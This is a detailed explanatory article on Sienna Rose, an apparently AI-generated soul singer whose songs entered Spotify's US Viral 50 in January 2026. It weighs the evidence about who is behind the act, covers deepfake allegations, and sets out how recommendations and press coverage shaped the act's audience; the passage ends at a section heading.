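# Sienna Rose: the AI-generated soul singer with three songs in Spotify's Viral 50

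## What happened in January 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

Sienna Rose is the name on a catalogue of soul and R&B songs that began to appear on streaming services in September 2025. In January 2026, three of the songs were in the Viral 50 for the United States, a chart in which the streaming service Spotify ranked songs by how fast they were spreading. Journalists looked for the singer but didn't find one. Deezer, a French streaming service that checks recordings for traces of AI, flags most of the albums as AI-generated. No human singer has come forward, and nobody has publicly identified the person or company behind the name.

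### From the first releases to the BBC's report

Sienna Rose's first release was a six-song EP in September 2025. FBC News' *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report, reports at least 45 tracks released between 28 September and 5 December, or about two every three days. Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50* reports ten albums in the last four months of the year. The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?*, a reprint from Singapore's Straits Times, mentions a debut in 2024. This is probably a mistake, since the same article dates the best-known song, "Into the Blue", to September 2025.

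On 12 January 2026, the pop star Selena Gomez used Sienna Rose's "Where Your Warmth Begins" in an Instagram post. The next day, in a post that New Hit Singles reproduced, an X user wrote that an AI artist had three songs in Spotify's "top 50" and that probably nobody knew it.

Three American publications covered the story on 14 January. Rolling Stone concluded that all signs pointed to AI, and Deezer confirmed to the magazine that its software had flagged many of Rose's albums and songs. Stereogum identified the chart as "Viral 50 – USA" and listed Rose's three songs on it: "Into the Blue", "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins". Consequence reported that the act had first appeared as a white singer with an acoustic guitar. On 16 January, The Times of London concluded that Rose very probably did not exist.

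The BBC reported a day later that "Into the Blue" had more than five million plays, a figure many later articles repeat. Its reporter had also contacted two record companies with some link to the name Sienna Rose, one of which had not replied by publication.

The music is neo-soul, a modern form of soul that borrows from jazz. The BBC's report compared its jazzy guitar lines and smooth vocals to Norah Jones and Alicia Keys. A listener who discovered it through the British singer Olivia Dean's music thought it sounded similar but more generic.

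The chart entries are established, and Deezer's software does flag most of the albums. Those flags are strong evidence that the recordings are AI-generated. The evidence that the woman in the pictures does not exist is weaker, resting on how the pictures look and the lack of any concert or interview. The BBC allowed that a real singer might be working under a pseudonym, perhaps because of a contract dispute. The operator, meaning the person or company that runs the act, is unknown.

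### What the Viral 50 measured

In March 2026, Spotify's help pages described its viral charts, including the Viral 50, as capturing "the songs gaining the most buzz". Placement depended on a song's recent rise in plays, how often people shared it and how many people had recently discovered it. The global chart drew on all listeners, and each regional chart only on listeners in that region. Much of the coverage wrongly treated the Viral 50 as a list of Spotify's most popular songs.

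Spotify's editors did not influence the Viral 50 ranking, according to HipHop-N-More's *Spotify Discontinues Viral Charts; Releases Statement* (2026), and the company never revealed the exact criteria. So nobody outside Spotify can say whether Rose's songs got in mainly through shares or through a jump in plays. According to a reply on Spotify Community, the company's user forum, the Viral 50 depends mainly on sharing, including activity on blogs and social media, while the Top 50 shows only the most-streamed songs.

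Suppose one song has had a million plays a day in the United States for a month. Another went from 2,000 plays a day to 60,000 within a week, mostly among people who had never heard it before and then sent it to their friends. The first song belongs in the Top 50 but might not make the Viral 50, because its popularity isn't changing. The second could rank high in the Viral 50 with far too few plays for the Top 50.

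If Rose's "Into the Blue" came out in late September, its five million plays by 17 January average roughly 45,000 a day worldwide, which is a lot for an unknown singer. The viral chart responded to the recent rise in plays, which this average doesn't show.

Several reports therefore need correcting. The A.V. Club's *The hottest neo-soul artist on Spotify doesn’t exist* placed three songs in "the Spotify top 50". The post on X used the same words, so the wording may have come from social media. Other outlets, including the BBC, wrote "Viral Top 50", which refers to the right chart but could still be confused with the Top 50. IBTimes UK's *Is Sienna Rose an AI Singer?* said Rose had topped the viral chart three times, apparently a mistake for having three songs on it.

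TechRadar's *We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners* described Rose as "nearly topping" the chart, without giving a position for any of the songs. Its writer also found it odd that an artist ahead of Djo, A$AP Rocky and PinkPantheress "in the Spotify charts" should have only 3,867 followers on TikTok. If the chart in question was the Viral 50, part of the oddity goes away: a newcomer could pass famous names there without having anything like their audience. (The follower count may still be telling for other reasons.)

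Reports differ on how many songs Rose had in the Viral 50, probably because they refer to different charts. Consequence and Stereogum reported three on the American chart, while a caption from the outlet Newsroom ZA, reproduced by iMusician, lists two on the global chart.

Spotify retired its viral charts, including the Viral 50, in May 2026, and by July had removed the description of them from its help page. The company now points listeners to its main charts and to Viral Hits, a playlist whose songs its staff choose. Radio Facts' *Spotify Retires Viral Charts, Pushes Users to Viral Hits Playlist*, drawing on Billboard, notes that an automatic ranking was open to manipulation and that prominent AI projects had recently appeared in it. Spotify did not give either as a reason for retiring the charts.

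### Plays and monthly listeners

Reports on Rose measure audience by play counts and monthly listeners. A song's play count is its total plays since release, so it normally only grows. Monthly listeners are the number of different accounts that played an artist on Spotify in the past 28 days. Someone who hears one Rose song in a playlist counts once, as does someone who plays the whole catalogue every evening, and both drop out of the figure after 28 days without a play.

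The January coverage gives different figures for Sienna Rose's monthly listeners because the number was rising at the time. Consequence reported 2.7 million on 14 January. The Star later reported more than 3.2 million, and TechRadar 3.6 million.

The main Sienna Rose profile had fallen to around 438,000 monthly listeners by September 2026, about an eighth of TechRadar's figure, according to a post by the music distributor RouteNote (2026). Consequence had predicted such a drop because, it said, other AI artists had lost listeners once people learned they were AI.

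The play count complicates that explanation a little, because listeners eventually left, but not immediately after the exposure. "Into the Blue" had passed 12 million plays by 6 March, according to *Is pop star Sienna Rose really a singer?* (Morris, 2026). It gained about seven million plays in the seven weeks after the BBC's report, or about 145,000 a day, three times the earlier average. Some of these must have come from people who were curious after reading the news.

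### Music generators, and what counts as AI-generated

A music generator is a program that turns a text description or lyrics into a finished recording. Suno and Udio are the two that come up most often in this case. A Suno user might type "slow neo-soul ballad about rain, female voice, jazz guitar" and get back a complete song with vocals and instruments.

An AI-generated song is a recording whose vocals and instruments both come from such a program. The term describes the recording, not the composition, so a song is still AI-generated if a person wrote the prompt or even all of the lyrics. The Velvet Sundown, a band that spread online in the summer of 2025, is a clear example. Billboard journalist Kristin Robinson described its music on Science Friday as fully AI-generated, with AI-generated images to go with it. An AI act is an artist name and public image, like the Velvet Sundown's, under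 which an operator releases AI-generated songs.

An AI-assisted song is a recording by human performers in which AI did part of the work. For example, a soul band might play and sing everything itself, then use AI to mix the recording.

Real cases can be harder to place. The BBC reports that the British dance act Haven made its song "Run" with an AI clone of the singer Jorja Smith's voice. Streaming services removed it after industry bodies complained, and a version with human vocals reached the UK Top 10 in January 2026. If people made the rest of the first version, it was AI-assisted, though the machine did a very large share of the work, since most listeners would say that the voice *is* the song. Spotify told the BBC, in a remark that The Star also carried, that there is not always a clean division between AI music and the rest. Cases like "Run" support that claim, but it is less convincing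 as a comment on Rose, because a program was suspected of making her recordings in their entirety. Recordings made that way would not be hard to classify, even if other cases are unclear.

In January, some listeners thought that Rose was a real person who used AI to create her music, TechRadar reported. If such a person sang on the recordings and used AI for the backing, the songs would be AI-assisted. If she only typed prompts and lent the project her face, they would still be AI-generated. Proof that the woman exists would therefore not show how the recordings were made, and proof that her face was invented would not rule out a human singer.

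### Detectors and AI tags

A detector is software that estimates from the audio whether a song came from a music generator. Deezer's detector is the source of the finding that most of Rose's albums are AI-generated. Because a detector analyzes only sound, it can't determine whether the photographs show a real person or who receives the money.

An AI tag is a notice telling listeners that a song, album or artist is AI-generated. Deezer's tag reads "This album includes tracks detected as AI-generated". A company can detect AI-generated music without tagging it. On 14 January, after Deezer had confirmed that it flagged many of Rose's albums, Stereogum could find the notice on only one of them. Deezer later told TechRadar that most of the albums were both detected and "clearly tagged".

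Some tags apply to the artist rather than the music. In August 2026, Spotify introduced a badge called AI Persona, which marks profiles that present an AI-generated artist (Euronews, *Spotify moves to expose the AI-generated artists flooding its platform*, 2026). In principle, a service could therefore tag Rose's songs without tagging the profile, or the reverse.

A tag can also come from a song's supplier instead of a detector. Apple Music responded to a list of untagged songs by asking their record companies and distributors to review them and add the tags. (Distributors deliver recordings to streaming platforms and pass on the royalties.) The tag then depends partly on what the supplier is willing to disclose, and an operator who wants listeners to believe the singer is human has little reason to disclose anything.

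*Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) summarises an investigation that The Guardian published on 7 December 2026, almost eleven months after the first reports on Rose. The investigation found that the same AI-generated release could carry a tag on one service and none on another, and Rose's catalogue was among the examples. A missing tag therefore does not show that a human sang the song.

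## The releases, pictures and companies behind the name

An operator needs recordings, cover pictures, a biography and a distributor to put an act like Sienna Rose on Spotify. RouteNote, a distributor, lists the work a person may still have done for Rose: choosing ideas, writing or editing lyrics, generating the songs, picking the best results, creating the images and marketing the artist. Nobody has come forward to describe that work, so outsiders have had to rely on public information, mainly release dates, old album covers, social media posts and the names of companies attached to the songs.

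### How many songs there are

Rose released at least 45 songs in 69 days in the autumn of 2025, or about one every day and a half, according to a BBC count that FBC News reprinted. The six-song EP from September may have been the first of these releases.

In *Spotify needs to start labeling AI-generated music before it's too late*, a February 2026 Los Angeles Times commentary, Frantz counted 37 Sienna Rose songs released since September. Frantz noted that Taylor Swift took two years to release about as many on her last two studio albums. Sienna Rose's rate is modest for someone with a music generator, who could make a dozen versions of a song in an afternoon, keep one and still exceed it.

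Other counts of the catalogue differ. iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists* lists three EPs, one album and 36 tracks, most of them from September to December. Inquirer, a Philippine news outlet, gives 44 tracks. Consequence reported ten albums for the last four months of 2025.

Deletions probably explain part of this. According to Consequence, whoever runs the act removed older albums from Spotify but left them on Tidal, another streaming service. The BBC counted uploads over a fixed period, so a later deletion would not necessarily lower its figure. Counting only the songs still on Rose's Spotify page would give a smaller number, and the totals of 36 and 37 may well have been reached this way. One new song could account for the difference between them.

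The ten albums are harder to reconcile with 45 songs. They would average four or five songs each, fewer than the first EP. Consequence may have counted EPs and singles as albums, or the same songs may have appeared on several releases. The BBC may also have left out songs from the deleted albums, in which case the true total is well above 45.

The starting date is uncertain too. Other outlets give dates similar to The Star's 2024 debut date, which had looked like a slip. Inquirer dates the 44 tracks to between 2024 and 2026, and Headphonesty's *A Breakout Pop Artist Went Viral With 2.7 Million Fans* spreads the ten albums over roughly two years. All three may have relied on the same date on a streaming page. Uploaders supply these dates, which can be wrong.

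Another possibility is that a different Sienna Rose released something in 2024. Streaming services sometimes put the music of two artists with the same name on one page, and Sienna Rose is a fairly ordinary name. RouteNote refers to the "main" Sienna Rose profile on Spotify, which suggests there is at least one other. Neither explanation would change the BBC's figure for the rate of release in autumn 2025, which is based on a specific range of dates.

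### From a red-haired guitarist to a soul singer

Consequence traced three versions of the singer. In September 2025 she was a pale redhead with an acoustic guitar. She soon became a brunette, and then a Black woman singing R&B, the version that went viral. Consequence found the evidence on Tidal, which still had the older albums after they disappeared from Spotify.

Consequence gives no date for either change, but both must have come quickly. If "Into the Blue" came out in September, as The Star reported, it was released in the same month as the redhead's picture. The soul singer may have replaced her by the end of that month, or the operator may have changed the picture after the profile's best song was already out. A profile picture is easy to replace without changing the recordings.

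A single operator trying out different looks is a simpler explanation than three different singers who happened to share a page. Three singers are conceivable, given how services handle artists with the same name, but all three would have had to release music within the same four months.

Headphonesty wrote that the operator erased the white guitarist when she failed to attract an audience. That is plausible, but the article gives no listening figures for the early albums, and the operator has never explained the decision. We also don't know how much of the later success came from the new face, which critics have found especially objectionable. The style of music also changed, and some of the songs may have suited Spotify's listeners better.

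RouteNote points out that AI makes it cheap to run several virtual performers, each aimed at a different genre. The obvious way is to give each one its own name. Rose's operator instead kept the same name, which may have saved the work of building a new profile but left the earlier attempts where a reporter could find them.

Houghton reported on 7 December 2026 that Tidal would start removing AI-generated music the following week. If it removes Sienna Rose's early albums, it will no longer show the earlier faces, and anyone checking Consequence's account will have to rely on screenshots.

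The pictures on Rose's social media had a consistent style. The BBC described a set of very similar headshots on Instagram, all in the same gauzy light, and Headphonesty noticed soft lighting, closed eyes and vintage microphones. On streaming platforms, however, iMusician noticed that her appearance varied across photographs and release covers. This is unsurprising if those included pictures of the redhead or the brunette. If they showed only the soul singer, the variation would be expected from an image generator that was given a similar description each time but no fixed model for the face. Makeup and retouching can also change how a real singer looks, so the differences alone aren't enough to tell whether she exists.

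### The Instagram and TikTok accounts

The BBC knew of an Instagram account for Rose with headshots, although the first reports in January said Rose had no social media presence. The account was deactivated when the BBC published its report. Videos under the username siennarosely then began to attract attention on Instagram and TikTok.

It's unclear whether the Instagram account with the videos was the old one or a replacement. Headphonesty reported that all the photographs were gone and only short videos (reels) remained, which suggests that somebody had cleared out the old account and reopened it. iMusician wrote that Rose's earliest social media activity was only two weeks old, which could mean the account was new or that its earlier posts had been removed.

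In the best-known video, the woman responds to claims that she does not exist by saying "I feel real". Before publishing its article, iMusician found that the video had disappeared from the Instagram account, though the outlet Newsroom ZA had already reposted it. The video is probably the one TechRadar found on TikTok, captioned "just had to address this", with 2.3 million views.

That was almost 600 views for each of the account's 3,867 followers. The small following had puzzled TechRadar. A new account would explain much of it, because people who found the video through the controversy had little reason to subscribe.

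Most of the other videos showed the woman posing and lip-syncing to the songs. iMusician also found a clip in which she appeared to sing acoustically and photographs that were supposed to show her as a child. On Instagram, TechRadar found her as a guest on a podcast with no name. The host was unrecognisable, with a vacant expression and wandering eyes.

The captions described an ordinary music career. One read "can't wait to perform this for yall", and another suggested that she might go on tour in 2026. In September 2026, RouteNote still knew of no live performances. According to iMusician, some users also said that comments calling her AI-generated had been deliberately deleted. An account's owner can delete comments on both platforms, but the claim is hard to check afterwards.

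iMusician considered the videos much more convincing than the still images that the Velvet Sundown had used about six months earlier. They still contained errors. The woman's mouth often opened without forming the words of the song, a painting on the wall behind her changed during a clip, and the writing on a jersey dress made no sense. The last two are particularly hard to explain as bad acting or poor lip-syncing.

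These errors are good evidence that a program made or altered the videos. They are weaker evidence about the person who released the songs, because someone else may run the accounts, which TechRadar described as "accounts claiming to be her". The videos appeared just as the name was becoming famous, when an impostor would have had an obvious reason to use it. The person who released the songs is still more likely to own the accounts, especially if the old Instagram account was the one that reopened, but the reports don't establish this.

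### Claims that the videos copied real women

Several people have alleged that the woman in the videos has somebody else's body. The most detailed account comes from Gracie Nielson, a fashion and lifestyle creator with 600,000 followers. HyprFans' *Human Creators Are Watching AI Steal Their Content* reports that in January she came across a TikTok video of Sienna Rose wearing the same outfit as her, low-slung blue jeans and a yellow crop top, in the same pose and apparently the same room. Nielson said it was her house and her body, "just with somebody else's face".

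A TikTok user called snickerdoodle.xo posted a video alleging that Rose's account was using another person's footage, and tagged the creator jolinajurga. AI Musicpreneur, a blog for people who make music with AI, reproduced the post and treated the allegation as proven. A second TikTok user, 4certified_2_yapper0, claimed to have found "the original lady" with help from commenters and pointed to an account called e111e.

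Nielson's account is the strongest of these, since she was describing her own home and clothes. The other two come from third parties who noticed a resemblance. iMusician was more cautious than AI Musicpreneur and said the claims still needed verification.

If these claims are true, the videos are deepfakes, perhaps of the kind iMusician calls full-body reenactment or body puppetry. A program tracks the gestures and movements of a real person in a video, creates a different person who performs them, and reconstructs the background around the new figure. A simple face swap changes the face and leaves most of the picture alone.

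The mistakes iMusician noticed fit the more elaborate method better. Someone who only swapped a face would have no reason to change a painting on the wall, but a program that redrew the room could easily get the painting wrong. HyprFans also wrote that the setting appeared to be a replica of Nielson's home, which is compatible with a reconstructed background. None of this shows which program the operator used, and a video generated from a single photograph of Nielson might contain similar mistakes.

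The allegation matters to whether Rose exists. A viewer who sees natural movements and a lived-in room may reasonably conclude that a real woman was standing there. According to Nielson, there was one, but she was not Sienna Rose and hadn't agreed to appear.

It also raises legal questions that a wholly invented singer would not. iMusician notes that the maker of a video usually holds the rights to the footage, so using it without permission could infringe copyright. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires people who make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

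### Nostalgic Records and the shared biography

The BBC reported that two record companies have some connection to Rose. Nostalgic Records lists her on its website, and several of her songs appear to carry a credit to Broke, an independent American company. Inquirer and Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, also name the two companies, but they took this from the BBC.

A biography on Nostalgic's website describes Rose as "London-based" and "not just a performer, but a storyteller of the heart". Frantz found the second phrase in Rose's Spotify biography too. It also appears in Music of Our Desire's *Sienna Rose*, an artist page that classifies her as a mainstream electronic artist and offers to notify fans when she announces a show.

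The text on that page names a debut project, *Velvet Embrace*, and traces her sound to the "analog textures" of 1960s soul. It doesn't mention London, so the claim that Rose lives there may rest only on Nostalgic's website. The A.V. Club thought the Spotify biography read like ChatGPT's work. In January 2026 the biography also called her "anonymous", an unusual description for a new singer to use. A version that mentioned 1960s soul was still on Spotify in September, long after the news reports.

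The shared wording means the biographies have a common origin. If Nostalgic wrote the original, it probably either controls Rose's Spotify profile or works with whoever does. But the text was public, so Nostalgic could have copied it from Spotify, as a concert website could. Comparing the dates when each version first appeared would help, but the reports don't include them.

Frantz went further and called Rose "apparently the creation of Nostalgic Records", describing it as a company that deals only in AI acts and has had success with several. Of all the coverage, this comes closest to naming an operator. But the commentary gives no source, and other published accounts of Nostalgic add little to the entry on its website. A company that specialises in AI acts would be a natural owner of this one, but it could have taken on the act after somebody else created it.

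### Broke's credit on the songs

The connection to Broke differs because it concerns the recordings. Headphonesty says Rolling Stone also linked several of the songs to the company. A company credit on a streaming service usually identifies who owns or has licensed a recording, but it doesn't identify who sang or generated it.

The BBC reported that Broke had previously helped turn viral artists such as bbno$ and Ndotz into chart successes. Such a company may sign a song after it has begun to spread. If Broke did this with Rose, it would explain why the BBC found the company credited on several songs rather than the whole catalogue, and Broke may have had no part in making them.

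When the BBC checked Broke's website, its list of artists did not include Rose but did include Haven, a dance act known for using AI. Haven's inclusion makes it less likely that Broke would have rejected Rose on principle, but it is not evidence that Broke created her.

The two connections are compatible. For example, Nostalgic could have created the act and licensed its most successful songs to Broke, or an unknown operator could have made separate arrangements with both companies. Broke had not answered the BBC's questions by publication, and Eastern Eye wrote that neither company had explained who Rose was.

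### Let Babylon Burn and the missing operator

The album *Honey On The Moon* also features a third name, Let Babylon Burn, whose Spotify biography describes an independent artist from Norway who leans towards reggae. Stereogum noticed that this biography mentions "AI-enhanced creativity", while Rose's did not mention AI.

Stereogum called Let Babylon Burn "definitely AI-generated". The biography mentions self-written lyrics, acoustic music and recording alongside AI, which could describe either AI-generated or AI-assisted songs. Still, somebody behind one of the two names on the album acknowledged using AI.

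*Honey On The Moon* was also the only album on which Stereogum had found Deezer's AI tag. The tag means that an album includes AI-generated tracks but doesn't identify them, so they could have been Rose's, Let Babylon Burn's or both. Deezer later said it had flagged most of Rose's albums, so her collaborator was probably not the only reason for the tag.

This could mean that a Norwegian musician runs Sienna Rose, since an operator with two AI acts might well put them on the same album. But two operators could also have worked together, as human musicians do. The public clues point to London, the United States and Norway, but the London and Norwegian ones come from promotional biographies that nobody seems to have verified.

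Some operators of AI acts identify themselves, such as Telisha Jones, who writes the lyrics for Xania Monet and appeared on the television programme CBS Mornings. In September 2026, RouteNote found no such person for Rose and described her as a virtual artist run by an unidentified person or team. In December, Houghton included her among well-known AI acts, also without naming anyone behind her.

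Rose's distributor probably knows more about who is behind the name, because it must have an account to which it pays her royalties. The account might belong to a record company instead of the person who made the songs, but that company would presumably know whom it was dealing with.

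## How the songs reached millions of listeners

Rose's distributor delivered her songs to Spotify, but delivery alone brings a song almost no listeners. Stereogum reported that Deezer said it was receiving more than 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, 34% of its new music. That implies about 147,000 new tracks in total each day, or ten million in the 69 days in which Rose released her 45 songs. Distributors usually send a song to all the large services, so the competition on Spotify was probably similar.

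Nobody has published a breakdown of where Rose's plays came from. Spotify has described how its recommendations work, and a few listeners have said how they came across her. The rest of how her songs spread has to be inferred.

### Recommendations to Olivia Dean's listeners

Automatic recommendation is the best-documented way the songs reached listeners. A BBC report reprinted by FBC News quotes an X user who had just started listening to Olivia Dean and said that "within two days Spotify recommended Sienna Rose".

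Spotify considers a user's "taste profile" the most important input to its recommendations. The profile reflects what the person searches for, plays, skips and saves. Spotify's algorithms also use the behaviour of other listeners and characteristics of the music, such as genre and release date.

If many Olivia Dean listeners also play "Into the Blue" to the end, Spotify has a reason to recommend the song to other Dean listeners, whoever made it. But this only works once a song has some listeners, so a new act needs another way to find its first ones.

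Glenn McDonald, a former Spotify data engineer, told Rolling Stone in 2025 that streaming services were moving away from methods based on what people listen to and towards AI systems that can choose songs by how they sound. If Spotify did this with Rose, a recording that closely resembled current neo-soul could have reached Dean's listeners before it had much of an audience. Spotify doesn't mention sound in its own examples, so they don't confirm McDonald's account.

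Frantz wrote that Rose's popularity had risen "in tandem" with that of Dean, who won the Grammy for best new artist in February 2026. As Dean gained listeners, Spotify had more people to whom it might recommend Rose. Both singers could also have become more popular because more people wanted to hear neo-soul.

A Reddit user quoted by IBTimes UK looked at the artists that Spotify listed as popular with Rose's fans and said the section was full of AI R&B acts. All of them had released music only in 2025, and each had hundreds of thousands of monthly listeners. The user may have mislabeled some of them as AI. If the user was right, the same people were probably hearing several AI acts, perhaps because Spotify's recommendations led from one to the next. Bots playing these acts together could produce the same pattern.

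Some listeners suspected Spotify of favouring AI-generated music. The Star reported that Spotify told the BBC it does not create or own music and neither promotes nor penalises tracks made with AI tools. Even under neutral rules, a close imitation of a popular singer has an advantage because Spotify's system recommends music similar to what people already play.

Deezer told TechRadar that it removes fully AI-generated tracks from its algorithmic recommendations. If recommendations made Rose popular, she should have had a much smaller share of listening on Deezer than on Spotify. Neither company has published the figures needed to test this.

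### Autoplay, playlists and a large catalogue

The Star also reported a second route, described by a TikTok user called Destiny. She said she listened to Olivia Dean "all the time" and discovered Rose because Spotify continued with AI artists when her playlists ended. This feature, called autoplay, adds recommended songs after a playlist or album finishes unless the user turns it off.

Autoplay can bring a song listeners who didn't choose it. Someone who is cooking may let an unfamiliar ballad play because it doesn't bother them enough to skip it. Spotify uses both listening and skipping as information about taste, so an inoffensive song could register as liked by people who barely noticed it. This may have helped Rose, though no one outside Spotify has the skip rates for her songs.

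Spotify also has a radio feature, which builds a long sequence of songs around an artist or track. It probably brought listeners to Rose much as autoplay did, but none of the listeners quoted in the coverage mentions it.

The size of her catalogue may have helped too. Release Radar, a personalised Spotify playlist, offers new releases similar to music a user has played. An act that releases a song every day and a half has many more chances to appear there than one that releases an album every two years. The operator also didn't need to predict which songs people would like. Three of at least 45 made the Viral 50, and the others cost little to make.

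The Velvet Sundown's songs had already appeared in Discover Weekly, another personalised Spotify playlist, in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). Music Tomorrow's *Inside Spotify’s Recommender System* cites a report that attributes more than a third of new artist discoveries on Spotify to "Made for You" sessions, the company's name for personalised listening. An older Spotify post, *Amplifying Artist Input in Your Personalized Recommendations*, reports that users played an artist for the first time 16 billion times a month. Rose's peak of about four million monthly listeners was a tiny fraction of that, so the system could have supplied them without giving her special treatment.

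Playlists made by users may also have spread the songs, though the reports on Rose don't identify any that did. Putting "Safe With You" between two Olivia Dean songs exposes it to anyone who plays the list and gives Spotify evidence that the songs belong together.

They don't mention a playlist compiled by Spotify's staff either. Spotify employees have said that its editors watch activity on and off the platform, and add songs to more playlists when listeners respond well. Rose's numbers could have attracted the editors' attention, but that is only a possibility.

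The operator may also have paid for extra exposure through Spotify's Discovery Mode, though there is no public evidence of this. An artist or record company in the programme marks songs as priorities, which makes Spotify more likely to recommend them, and Spotify takes a commission on some of the resulting plays. An operator with almost no recording costs could easily afford the commission.

### TikTok and the Viral 50

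iMusician wrote that "Into the Blue" had gone viral on social media, but gave no figures or dates for this. The siennarosely videos probably came too late to start the rise, since her songs were already in the chart when they drew attention. Other people may have used the songs in their own videos earlier, as users of TikTok and Instagram often do.

At least some listeners, including Destiny, found Rose on Spotify and then talked about her on TikTok. Another TikTok user, Elosi57, liked a song, looked up the profile and concluded that it was AI. Posts like these gave people who had never heard Rose a reason to look for her.

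A song had to be spreading already to enter the Viral 50. According to RouteNote, a song usually takes off on TikTok or Instagram, then gains plays on Spotify and enters the viral chart, which brings it more listeners. Users could play the Viral 50 from beginning to end like any other playlist, so they could hear Rose without searching for her.

Other AI acts did well on the Viral 50. Consequence reported that "Walk My Walk", by the AI country act Breaking Rust, had spent weeks on the list. Frantz counted six fully AI-generated songs among Spotify's 50 top "trending" songs in the United States in late January, apparently meaning the Viral 50. Rose's entry was therefore not unusual enough to need a celebrity to explain it.

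### Selena Gomez's Instagram post

On 12 January 2026, the day after the Golden Globes, Selena Gomez posted photographs from the event on Instagram with "Where Your Warmth Begins" as the soundtrack. Two days later, The A.V. Club reported that the post had 1.3 million likes.

Consequence reported on 14 January that "Gomez or her team" had already removed the song that week, at about the time people began to question whether Rose existed. The photographs apparently stayed up. The BBC, Stereogum and The Star reported that only the song had been removed, although Inquirer and TechRadar wrote that the whole post had been taken down.

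Gomez does not appear to have commented publicly. The reports quote neither her nor a representative, so it isn't known who chose the song, whether that person thought Rose was human, or why the song was removed. Embarrassment over the AI claims is the obvious explanation for the removal, and the timing fits. Several headlines and articles said Rose had "fooled" Gomez, which slightly overstates the evidence.

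The dates make it unlikely that Gomez made Rose famous. On 13 January, the X user who drew attention to the three charting songs wrote that Gomez had "just posted" one of them. Spotify usually published its daily charts by 6 p.m. Eastern time on the following day. If the Viral 50 kept to this timetable, the chart visible for most of 13 January covered 11 January, before the post. The chart published that evening would have reflected only one day of Gomez's influence.

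Gomez also used only one of the three songs, "Where Your Warmth Begins", which wasn't the most popular. People who liked it could have gone on to play "Into the Blue", but a large number would have had to do so very quickly for that song to enter the chart by the next day.

The monthly listeners are even harder to attribute to Gomez. Consequence's figure of 2.7 million on 14 January counted everyone who had played Rose since about 18 December, and Gomez's post was up for only the last two or three days of that period. Hearing the song on Instagram did not count as a Spotify play. For the post to explain the figure, more than two million people would have had to open Spotify and play Rose within those days, which is very unlikely for a post with 1.3 million likes.

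The influence may even have run in the other direction, with Gomez or an employee finding the song because it was already spreading.

Gomez's post probably added listeners after 12 January, especially for "Where Your Warmth Begins", but its effect on the press is clearer. Although people had been speculating about Rose since 2025, according to Stereogum, the first three American articles appeared within two days of the post, and all three mentioned it. The BBC said the post had taken interest in Rose's identity "to a new level". Daily chart positions for the song from before and after 12 January would give a better estimate of the effect on listening, but the coverage didn't include them.

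### The audience from January to September

Journalists read Rose's monthly listeners off her Spotify profile on different days, which makes it possible to follow the audience roughly.

| Date in 2026 | Monthly listeners | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
| 14 January | 2.7 million | Consequence |
| 21 January | more than 3.2 million | The Star |
| Second half of January | 3.4 million | Newsroom ZA, in a caption reproduced by iMusician |
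| Second half of January | 3.6 million | TechRadar |
| February | more than 4 million | Frantz |
| September | about 438,000 | RouteNote |

Rose's audience peaked at around four million listeners. RouteNote cites tracking that showed her briefly approaching that number, while Frantz put her above it. September's figure, which appears to be the most recent published, is almost 90% lower. No figures were published for the months between, so the fall could have been steady or happened within a few weeks.

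Rose's listener count grew after the BBC's report appeared on 17 January. Because the count covers the previous 28 days, any figure from the second half of February would include only people who had played her after that report.

Most of Rose's listeners don't seem to have played her songs much. "Into the Blue", her most popular song, went from about 6.5 million plays around 24 January, by Inquirer's count, to 12 million on 6 March, an average of about 3.8 million every 28 days. She had around four million monthly listeners, so the song got slightly less than one play per listener per month. This excludes plays of her other songs, and all the figures are rounded. Still, people usually play a favourite song more than once a month, so much of the audience probably heard Rose in passing.

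### Why the audience grew and then shrank

Curiosity probably drove some of the growth. Articles about a singer who may not exist gave readers a reason to play a song and judge for themselves, as did the "I feel real" video for TikTok users. But many listeners probably missed the news, and Frantz thought most had no idea Rose was AI. Spotify may have kept recommending the songs as before, and Dean's Grammy may have brought in more people who liked similar music. Some listeners knew Rose was AI and kept listening, or at least admitted that the songs weren't bad.

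The news put some listeners off, as Consequence had predicted. One Bluesky user agreed with the remark that "once you know then it sounds soulless". But the audience was still growing a month after the main reports, so disappointment would have had to spread slowly or mostly affect people who heard the news later.

Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a report by the data company Luminate that found interest in AI music fell between May and November, with about a third of respondents indifferent. Such surveys don't settle the matter, because the decline came before the press exposed Rose, and what people say about AI music may differ from what they do when a pleasant song comes on.

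Rose could also have lost most of her audience without anyone turning against her. If each of her four million listeners had heard her once and never returned, she would have needed about 143,000 new listeners a day to stay at four million. At 438,000, she would have needed fewer than 16,000. Some listeners do come back, so the true numbers were lower, but an act whose audience comes mainly from autoplay and curiosity depends heavily on new listeners. Its count falls quickly when news coverage fades and its songs stop climbing the viral chart, as often happens to human singers with one viral hit.

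Changes at Spotify may have brought Rose fewer new listeners. One source of listeners, the Viral 50, ended in May, though her January hits had probably dropped off it by then. *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (Holt, 2026) reported in October that Spotify had also removed 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations. It is unclear whether these included Rose's, or whether Spotify removed them before the September count.

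Some of the listeners may also have been bots, automated accounts that play songs to inflate the numbers. iMusician considered it likely that bots produced Rose's early activity and that Spotify's algorithms then recommended her to real users, but it gave no evidence. Michigan Public reported that Deezer has judged most plays of AI-generated songs on its own service to be fraudulent, which makes the suspicion reasonable but isn't evidence about Rose in particular. If bots made up much of her audience, their removal could explain a large and sudden drop, though bots can't account for the listeners who described finding her through Olivia Dean.

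The operator may know more, because Spotify gives artists statistics on the sources of their streams. These should show how many of Rose's plays came from recommendations and playlists, and when those plays dwindled.

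## How listeners and reporters concluded that the singer was not real

Listeners suspected Sienna Rose before journalists did. Stereogum dated the speculation to 2025, and IBTimes UK quoted several Reddit comments without giving their dates. One user thought the cover photographs looked AI-generated and some of the vocals sounded robotic, and had become wary after learning that another act, Moon Soul, was AI. This comment is tentative and may be an early one. Another user decided within "5 seconds" on Apple Music, citing the glossy pictures and three albums since October. That user said they had not yet read "the article", so the comment must have followed the first press coverage.

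Selena Gomez's post on 12 January brought these doubts to a much larger audience. The press followed two days later.

### What each news report added

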